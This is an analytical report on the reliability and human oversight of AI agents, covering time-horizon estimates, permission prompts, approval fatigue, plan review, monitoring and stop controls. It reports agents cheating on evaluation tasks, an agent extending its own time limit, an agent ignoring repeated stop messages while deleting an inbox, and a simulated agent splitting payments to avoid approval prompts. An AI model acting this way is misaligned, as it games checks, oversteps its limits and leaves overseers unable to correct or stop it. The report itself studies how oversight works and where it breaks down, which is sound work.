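Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, but argue that agents are still far from that on realistic tasks. Below 100%, agents with equal accuracy can differ in reliability as much as A and B do, so improving a model's accuracy may not be enough to make it reliable.

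In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that high-stakes work without supervision needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, so they reject a straight-line projection of their early results, which would reach perfect reliability in about three years. The study doesn't establish that the two steps are equally hard, but if they are, that would explain why large gains in accuracy can leave an agent well short of what unattended work needs.

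### The price of higher reliability

METR's time horizons show how much shorter a task must be for an agent to succeed more often. METR times human experts on its tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a human needs. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve gives those chances of success. Task length is measured in human working time, so an agent with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task much sooner.

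On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. METR has since enlarged the set and corrected its fitting method. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as it stood on October 6, 2026 (the last column is the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon):

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
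|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 16 hours or more | 3.1 hours | about 0.18 |

The last ratio uses METR's estimate of 17.4 hours, but METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The other estimates also have wide margins of error, and the range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 61 hours.

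METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the relative gap between them isn't closing. If both double about every 129 days and the 80% horizon stays at 18% of the 50% horizon, agents reach 80% success on tasks of a given length ten or eleven months after they reach 50%. But an 80% success rate is still far too low for an agent to pay refunds unattended.

Horizons are harder to establish for newer models. METR's file has none for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures a sound measurement.

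### From 80% to 99%

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model for extending these figures to higher reliability. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). The 80% horizon is then 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. On the newer figures, Claude Opus 4.5 would have an 80% horizon of about 95 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes.

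Every ratio in the table is well below 0.32, so the agents do worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that lets the failure rate change with task length. Hamilton's analysis uses a shape parameter, which is 1 if the rate is constant and below 1 if it falls. The parameter was below 1 for every AI model he studied, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. A value of 0.6 implies that the 80% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is close to most of the ratios in the table.

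A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce this pattern even if the failure rate within each task were constant. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 20 hours on half its tasks and 1 hour on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 3.2 hours and its 80% horizon about 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, so the longest runs are mainly on easy tasks. GPT-5's split between tasks it always completed and tasks it never completed fits this explanation. The explanation also means the falling failure rate doesn't conflict with evidence that an agent's steps get worse late in a run, because METR compares whole tasks of different lengths.

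Estimates of the 99% horizon depend heavily on the choice of curve. Under Hamilton's model with a shape parameter of 0.6, an agent with a five-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of about 15 seconds. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better, and Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as Hamilton's. He slightly prefers Hamilton's but concludes that the true figure is very uncertain. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

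A company therefore can't work out from a published horizon whether an agent will succeed 99% of the time on its own tasks. METR's tasks are also mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work. For a short, repeated job such as refunds, the company can test the agent directly. If the agent completes 300 independent, representative test cases without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 99%. To be as confident that the rate is at least 99.9%, the company needs about 3,000 such cases without a failure.

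## Asking a person to approve actions and plans

If a company can't show that its agent is reliable enough to work alone, it can require a person to approve each consequential action. Many coding and browser agents work this way. The protection depends on how often the person refuses harmful actions, and recent experiments suggest that people approve many of them.

### How a permission prompt works

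Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to free up disk space, and the agent decides to delete a folder. The model writes a tool call containing the delete command. The harness compares the command with its rules, which might let the agent read any file but require approval for deletions. It pauses the run and shows the programmer a permission prompt, which usually contains the command and sometimes a short explanation from the agent. She can allow the command once, allow all similar commands from then on, or refuse. If she allows it, the harness runs the command and passes the output to the model. If she refuses, the harness reports the refusal to the model, which chooses another step.

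A refusal may cover less than the user intends. If she refuses a command to delete a folder because she wants to keep its contents, the agent might still empty the folder with a short script. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

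Allowing "similar" commands may also permit more than she intends. A rule that allows any Python command allows almost anything, since a Python script can delete files or send them to another computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule to allow shell commands. Many of these rules covered an entire programming language.

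### What the person needs

An approval prompt can stop a mistake only if the person has time to examine the request, enough context to know what the action will affect, the competence to recognize a harmful request, and the authority to refuse it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh similarly argue that users can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and can control it. They also hold employers responsible for giving users the time, authority and resources to intervene.

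A refund clerk could lack any of these. She may have only ten seconds per form, or see the amount but not the customer's earlier refunds. She may be new and not know the policy. Or she may be formally allowed to refuse, but her manager tracks how many refunds she processes per hour, so each refusal counts against her. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and keeping the reviewer's job separate from that of anyone who benefits from an approval.

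Approval prompts often leave out context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the harness had approved the action automatically, for example because the user had turned prompts off. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports fall into both groups). A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. These reports can't show how often prompts prevent damage, because a prompt that stopped a bad deletion would leave no damage to report.

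### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In an August 2026 article, Anthropic measured how often people refuse a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's actions.

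The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other two cells of this table follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the reviewer alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least with the commands that the reviewer missed.

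Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of why testers approved so many dangerous commands. If they had kept refusing 17%, they would have stopped about 36 of the 910 commands they approved. Even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five dangerous commands in six. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late refusal rates also come from different people. If careless testers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, that would account for some of the decline.

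The 13.6% figure may not apply to developers working on their own projects. The testers had nothing at stake, and some may have assumed, correctly, that a command in a test environment could do no real damage. A developer whose own database was at risk might check more carefully. On the other hand, the experiment covered only clearly dangerous commands, and commands that are harmful because of something the prompt doesn't mention would be harder to catch. Anthropic sells the product that includes the automated reviewer, so it had an interest in the comparison. The published results include how often the testers and the reviewer missed dangerous commands, but not how often they stopped harmless ones.

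In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a programmer's commentary on the article, Willison (2026) accepts that the automated reviewer is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that it missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

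### Approvals in ordinary use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click reflexively, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because if one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. The experiment is much stronger evidence because every substituted command should have been refused.

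Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands, but it doesn't necessarily mean that they catch dangerous plans. A user may reject a plan because she prefers a different design or has thought of something to add.

A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, and users refused 13.6% of them whenever a prompt appeared, prompts would stop only about 10% of dangerous commands overall.

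Switching approval prompts off can be sensible for someone who won't read them. If a prompt costs $0.10 of a programmer's time and a harmful command costs $500, a perfect reviewer should check every command when more than one in 5,000 is harmful. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful commands should do so only when more than one in 680 is. However, users who switch prompts off for routine commands usually switch them off for catastrophic ones too.

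### Why people stop checking

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators get less practice and lose track of what the system is doing when a machine takes over most of their work. They still have to take over when something goes wrong, and these are the rare, difficult cases they are now least prepared to handle. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing happens to people who oversee agents. For example, a clerk who once calculated every refund will be slower to notice a wrong one after a year of approving the agent's figures.

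Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Unlike approval fatigue, it can affect the first request as much as the fiftieth. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes a Volvo experiment in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. Automation bias could explain why the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved so many dangerous commands early on, although the experiment didn't test for it.

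A more reliable agent can make both problems worse, because a person who rarely finds an error has less reason to look for one. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) found some evidence of this. They asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had an error that the tests missed. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

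Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden error. This suggests that a failure makes people more careful and that a single success can undo the effect. But the group with the correct task in between had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

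More skilled programmers also fixed more of the hidden errors. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This supports Bainbridge's claim that an overseer needs skill. It doesn't show that using agents erodes that skill, which would require following the same people over time.

These participants were reviewing finished code, not approving commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the two activities separately and know little about whether developers who review code carefully also look closely at the actions an agent asks to take.

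A person who can't realistically catch an error may still be blamed for it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and the human in an automated system similarly "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system fails, according to Elish's 2019 paper, as quoted in The Straits Times. If the refund clerk approves 400 forms a day and one of them sends $5,000 to a fraudster, the log will show that she approved it, but not whether she had the time or information to catch the error.

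Approval records can also mislead an agent's developers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to write confident requests that are easy to skim. They don't demonstrate this in a deployed system.

### Fewer prompts

The obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often. A sandbox, an environment that limits which files and websites an agent can reach, lets the harness approve actions inside it automatically. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this reduced the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. A session with 100 prompts would then have 16. Based on figures from Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands a user catches late in the session would rise from about 5% to perhaps 17%,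 so the user would still miss most of them.

Which approval prompts remain also matters. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that operates a web browser and runs code, requests approval based on whether an action can be undone. According to *Magentic-UI* (2025), developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a language model assesses each click to determine whether it needs approval.

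Twelve people tried the system for an hour each. Several wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after requesting the change themselves. Four wanted a third option besides accepting and refusing, such as proposing an alternative. The study recorded these preferences but didn't measure whether people caught more harmful actions when they received only the prompts they wanted.

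*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) uses a simulation to show how a policy with fewer prompts can fail. In each simulated session of ten tasks, every prompt is assumed to make the user more likely to approve the next one. Under a policy that asked only about payment amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.31 per session, of which 0.25 came from actions the policy allowed without asking. In one attack, the agent split a payment into amounts too small to trigger a prompt. This attack always succeeded without a limit on the total and never with one. The ranking of the policies depended on how quickly the simulated users tired, and no real users took part.

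Users could instead write rules in advance about which consequences they will accept. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The users' own rules blocked fewer overeager actions than either approval of each action or automated review. But people also explicitly approved most of the overeager actions while the agent was running. Users cannot easily foresee everything an agent might do in a day, and a rule that seems sensible in general may allow a particular action its author would have refused.

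### Showing the consequences

A prompt could show what an action will do instead of the command that does it. When an agent proposes to edit a file, many tools already show a diff, which marks the lines to be added and removed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that most prompts in real products concern commands, and that the user typically sees these as one line of raw text. A useful preview of a delete command might read "deletes 4,212 files, 310 of which have no backup". Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone.

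For a refund, the preview could read "pays $480 to an account this customer has not used before". The software that makes the payment has to produce this text, since the agent's description may be mistaken or false. The approval should apply only to that amount and account. Otherwise the agent could get approval for one payment and make another.

*Approve What, Exactly?* tests designs that tie approval to an action's effect in this way. On 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that may encounter prompt injection, the agent completed every task and asked for approval an average of 0.75 times per task. This kind of approval therefore need not hinder ordinary work. But the approvers were also simulated, so the test can't show how carefully a real clerk would read the preview.

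Some consequences are also hard to preview. Software can count the files a command will delete, but it can't easily predict everything an unfamiliar script will do, or detect that a colleague will need one of the deleted files tomorrow.

### Approving a whole plan

The user can also approve a plan before the agent starts. In Magentic-UI, the agent turns a request into a list of steps, each with a title, details and the name of the component that will carry it out. The user can edit the steps, ask for a new plan or accept the current one. The agent starts work only after the user accepts the plan, and it needs approval again if it has to change the plan later.

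Asking the user to approve a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one, at a moment when the user is thinking about the task. Seven of the 12 participants in the Magentic-UI study used this opportunity to add their own preferences. A plan is also easier to understand than a series of commands, because it shows what the steps are for.

A plan leaves out many of the details that can make an action harmful. "Remove outdated customer records" may be a sensible step, but it will cause harm if the agent picks the wrong records. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do. Reviewing a plan can catch a misunderstood goal, but a separate check is still necessary before an irreversible step.

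People may not be good at judging plans either. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some neither. All said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted participants' trust as calibrated if they trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one.

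Participants scored an average of 0.50 at judging the plan, which is what they would have scored by tossing a coin, and 0.64 at judging the execution. Both averages combine all four groups, so they don't show whether editing a plan helped people to judge it. Taking part in both planning and execution made the work more demanding. The tasks were simulated and the participants were not spending their own money, so they may have been less careful than real customers.

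A person can also approve actions in the middle of a task. Salerno and colleagues mention a study whose 48 participants preferred confirmations at chosen points within a task to a single confirmation at the end. For the refund agent, the natural point is just before the payment.

### Whether people notice a browser agent's errors

An agent that operates a browser leaves a long record of pages, clicks and explanations. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied whether people can find errors in such a record. They began with the sessions from the Magentic-UI study, in which 12 participants had the agent order a pizza, collect recipes and compare ticket prices at an aquarium.

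Participants completed 31 attempts, and 16 of them ended with a wrong result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. In the pizza task, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two. These errors had small consequences, but a wrong price in a company's order could go uncorrected in the same way.

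The researchers then tested three ways of summarizing the record with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but they took longer with the list. The tasks differed between the designs, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because the sequence of steps can look sensible even when the agent carried out one of them badly.

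A final experiment, with 12 new participants, tested an interface that combined the requirements and assumptions with links to the relevant parts of the record. Half the answers participants judged were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider a meaningful difference. Their published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

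With the new interface, participants who found an error did so in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks beside each requirement may have contributed to this higher confidence, because the interface repeated the agent's claims about which requirements it had met. A preview of consequences could have the same effect if the agent supplies its information.

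### Asking reviewers for their reasons

Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers be made to think before they can approve. In what they call pre-commitment, the reviewer records a decision before seeing the agent's. The refund clerk would read the customer's message, enter the amount she thinks the shop owes, and only then see the agent's figure. That way the agent's figure can't influence hers, and any difference between the two is a reason to look again. For high-stakes approvals, they also suggest questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

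Mitchell and colleagues don't test pre-commitment or questions about reasons on people overseeing agents. Pre-commitment also takes a lot of effort, because a clerk who works out every refund herself does most of the work the agent was supposed to save her. It makes more sense for the few refunds large enough to justify it. Questions about reasons take less effort, but a tired clerk could paste the same answer into every form. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

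The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests what a useful question would be. Participants did at least one check beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 tasks with hidden errors, so reminding them to check would have added little. In 23 of those tasks, all the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In one task, the agent's code left refunds out of a customer's balance. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance was zero. Asking "Which requirement have you not tested?" might have led more people to try that than asking "Are you sure?"

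Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic did something similar with its testers, but a company would do it regularly, with its own staff and its own kinds of error. If the shop planted 100 wrong refunds and its clerks caught 14, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably lie between about 8% and 22%. The shop could use that range to decide whether the clerks' approval is worth its cost, and reviewers who miss many planted errors could take a break or get more training. The shop would have to prevent the planted refunds from being paid even when a clerk approves them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees instead of improving the check.

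## Letting the agent run while a person watches or waits to be asked

A user who doesn't want to approve every action can watch the agent and interrupt it when something looks wrong. This works only if she notices the mistake in time and can stop the agent. She can also leave the agent alone until it asks her something, but then she depends on it to recognize when it should ask.

### What the watcher has to see

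Most agent products show a live record of the agent's plan, tool calls and results. Passi and Singh argue that builders often show this information because the software produces it easily, and that it does little to help users spot failures. They cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Someone reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read them.

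Looking only at results is quicker but misses other errors. Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test whether agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can do ordinary lab analyses by acceptable methods. One task was to average the speed of each fruit fly in a video and then average across the flies. The agent used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the team found the shortcut only when it went through the agent's steps.

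A well-chosen cue can help more than either the full record or the bare result. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher checked the data with a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should move in opposite directions, and he could see at a glance if they didn't. But the plot can still look plausible when every label is off by one video frame, which can happen when an agent moves data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one.

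For the refund agent, similar cues might be the total paid in the last hour, the number of refunds per customer, and any payment to a new account. A supervisor can read these much faster than a list of tool calls.

The laboratory team examined its agents' results and records after the runs rather than watching continuously. The leg plot is therefore an example of a useful cue, but it doesn't show that a person watching a live agent would catch the error in time. Passi and Singh describe cases in detail but don't measure how many errors people catch.

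They also discuss steering, by which they mean setting an agent's limits and instructions before it starts. Steering is best suited to mistakes that somebody can foresee. The team argued over how much of the scientific method to put in the prompt. A sparse prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a detailed one added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the detailed one cost more to run. Writing detailed instructions also takes the scientist's time, and if she spells out everything, she has done much of the work herself.

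Passi and Singh conclude that responsibility for oversight should lie with the companies that build and deploy agents as well as with users. They recommend that builders let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and that employers decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or require it to run again. The study's cases support the advice to builders well. The advice to employers is also sensible, but it rests more on reasoning, because the study doesn't compare workplaces that follow it with workplaces that don't.

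### Whether a person can react in time

The harm an agent does depends on how fast it acts and how long a person takes to notice a problem, decide to step in and stop the agent. Suppose a faulty refund agent pays out $50 by mistake every five seconds. If a supervisor notices after 40 seconds and needs another 20 to stop it, the shop loses $600. If she is away from her desk for ten minutes first, the shop loses another $6,000.

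Watching can limit harm that builds up over many actions, but it does little about a single large payment, which has gone through by the time the person watching sees it in the record. If the harness holds each payment in a visible queue for five minutes, she can cancel it during that time, as long as she looks at the queue.

Watching an agent constantly also takes up a programmer's time for the whole run, which might be 45 minutes. In practice, people check occasionally, so the interval between checks matters more than how quickly they can intervene.

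### A stop message that failed

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. But according to her account, reproduced by Willison (2026), her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier text because the model can only take in a limited amount at once. The condensed text no longer included her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk.

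Yue saw what was happening and messaged the agent from her phone at 6:00 p.m. to ask what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going. She ran to the computer it was on and shut down the processes by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

OpenClaw did have a stop command. Other users told Yue that the software recognized a message consisting only of the word "stop". Release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) show that its developers then added more stop phrases, including "stop openclaw", "do not do that", and stop words in several other languages. The software now also tolerates exclamation marks. The notes don't list "Stop don't do anything", and a stop phrase still has to be the whole message.

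Strict matching prevents an instruction like "don't stop until the inbox is empty" from being mistaken for a command to stop. But a person trying to save her email shouldn't have to remember the right phrase. A stop button avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on wording.

Yue's original safeguard had a similar weakness. Her instruction to wait was part of the conversation, so it worked only while the model still had it in context and followed it. If the harness had blocked every deletion until she confirmed it, compaction wouldn't have mattered. Afterwards the agent wrote that it would save her request as a permanent rule. Tom's Hardware explains that the file it used does survive compaction, but the model still has to follow what the file contains.

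### What a stop command has to do

Most importantly, stopping the agent must not depend on its cooperation. Software outside the model should end the process or refuse every further tool call, whatever the model writes next. Revoking the agent's passwords and access keys also helps, in case a process keeps running.

The control also has to be out of the agent's reach. Passi and Singh describe a problem that Sakana AI, a software company, found in 2024 while testing an agent for scientific research. The company had set a time limit on experiments. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A time limit in an editable file is much like any other obstacle to finishing the task, so an agent can try to remove it without any hostile motive.

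Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose an architecture in which separate software checks an agent's interactions with tools, data and other agents against a specification of what the application may do, so enforcing the limits doesn't depend on the agent's self-restraint. They have built a prototype of the core mechanisms.

A stop also has to reach everything the agent has started, including helper agents, background commands and queued requests. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that pauses in widely used agent frameworks did not always hold back actions running in parallel.

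The user must be able to stop the agent from wherever she supervises it. Yue could watch the deletions from her phone but couldn't stop them from there. A company can test for this kind of gap by having someone start a harmless bulk task, try to stop it from each device, and count the actions that still go through.

If the refund agent stops after paying a customer but before recording the payment, the next run may pay the customer again. After any stop, the harness should therefore show the user which actions finished, which never started, and which have an unknown status.

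### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervised Claude Code in ordinary use in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code then asked users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

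More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when it needs redirecting.

That interpretation is plausible, but other things could also raise the interruption rate. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt, while someone who has turned prompts off can only interrupt, so the same objection counts as a refusal in the first case and an interruption in the second. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks. The experienced users are an unusual group, too. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared on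 February 18, 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

The longest turns also grew. The length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from just under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes by January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements played a part. Most turns are far shorter, with a median of about 45 seconds, so a turn may end while the user is briefly looking away.

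Anthropic argues that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them. It cites its own staff's use of Claude Code, where the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded, and the success rate doesn't measure how much damage the remaining failures would do without supervision.

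On harder tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, it asks more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason, and these were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical background | 32% |
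| To collect test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was too slow, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | The user could carry on without more help | 7% |
| To ask for login details or access it lacked | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

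These data can't show whether the interruptions caught errors. At most about a third corrected something, and that group also includes cases where the user only added information. Suppose experienced users interrupt 90 of 1,000 turns, and 29 of those interruptions correct a mistake. That would be excellent supervision if 30 turns contained a serious mistake, but poor supervision if 300 did. Anthropic doesn't report how many turns contained mistakes or whether users stepped in before a mistake took effect. It acknowledges that the data also can't show whether Claude's questions came at the right moments.

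Anthropic also examined about a million tool calls made through its public interface, which other companies use to build their own agents. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in this sample.

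### When a question is worth asking

Developers can have an agent escalate in response to several triggers:

| Trigger | Example | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The agent is 60% sure it has found the right order | The model |
| Ambiguous goal | "Refund the chair", when the customer bought two | The model |
| Irreversible action | A payment to an outside account | The harness, from a list of actions |
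| Exceeded budget | The agent has paid out $5,000 today | The harness, from a running total |

The harness can enforce a budget without relying on the model's judgment. It can do the same for irreversible actions if its list of them is complete. Low confidence is a weaker trigger, because most agents' confidence barely distinguishes their successes from their failures. Ambiguity may be the hardest trigger to detect, since a model that settles on one meaning has no reason to ask about another. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes models that commit to a single interpretation and give a confident wrong answer.

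The cost threshold for escalation works only if asking leads to the right decision, and that depends on the question. Suppose the agent is 70% sure the customer means the cheaper chair, and refunding the wrong one costs the shop $50. Guessing then has an expected cost of $15. Asking the customer "Which chair would you like to return?" removes that cost, so it is worth doing even if it takes 50 cents of someone's time. Asking a clerk "Shall I go ahead?" is worth almost nothing, because a clerk who sees only the proposed refund can't tell that there was a second chair. If the refund would be the same for either chair, the question to the customer isn't worth asking either.

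A useful question also has to be one the user can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies software tasks, treats relevance to the task and the user's ability to answer as separate requirements. A customer who reports a bug can usually describe what she expected to happen, but she probably can't say which part of the program to change.

Models don't reliably choose good questions without help. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) argues that they favor safe, generic questions unless their training rewards them for reducing uncertainty. Li and colleagues found that prompting alone left models either asking about every request or asking vague questions. In their training method, a fixed reference model estimates how likely the correct answer is with and without the user's reply, and a question earns a higher reward the more the reply increases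 that likelihood. A separate reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask.

Each question also interrupts the user, and too many could cause the same fatigue as permission prompts. Combining several questions in one message could reduce interruptions, but in *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with missing information, compound questions were the most common fault that a judge model found in agents' questions.

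### Whether agents ask when they should

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran 300 sessions in a simulated company, using office tasks with some information removed. The agent could ask a simulated user, who always supplied exactly what was missing.

| Model | Sessions with at least one question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
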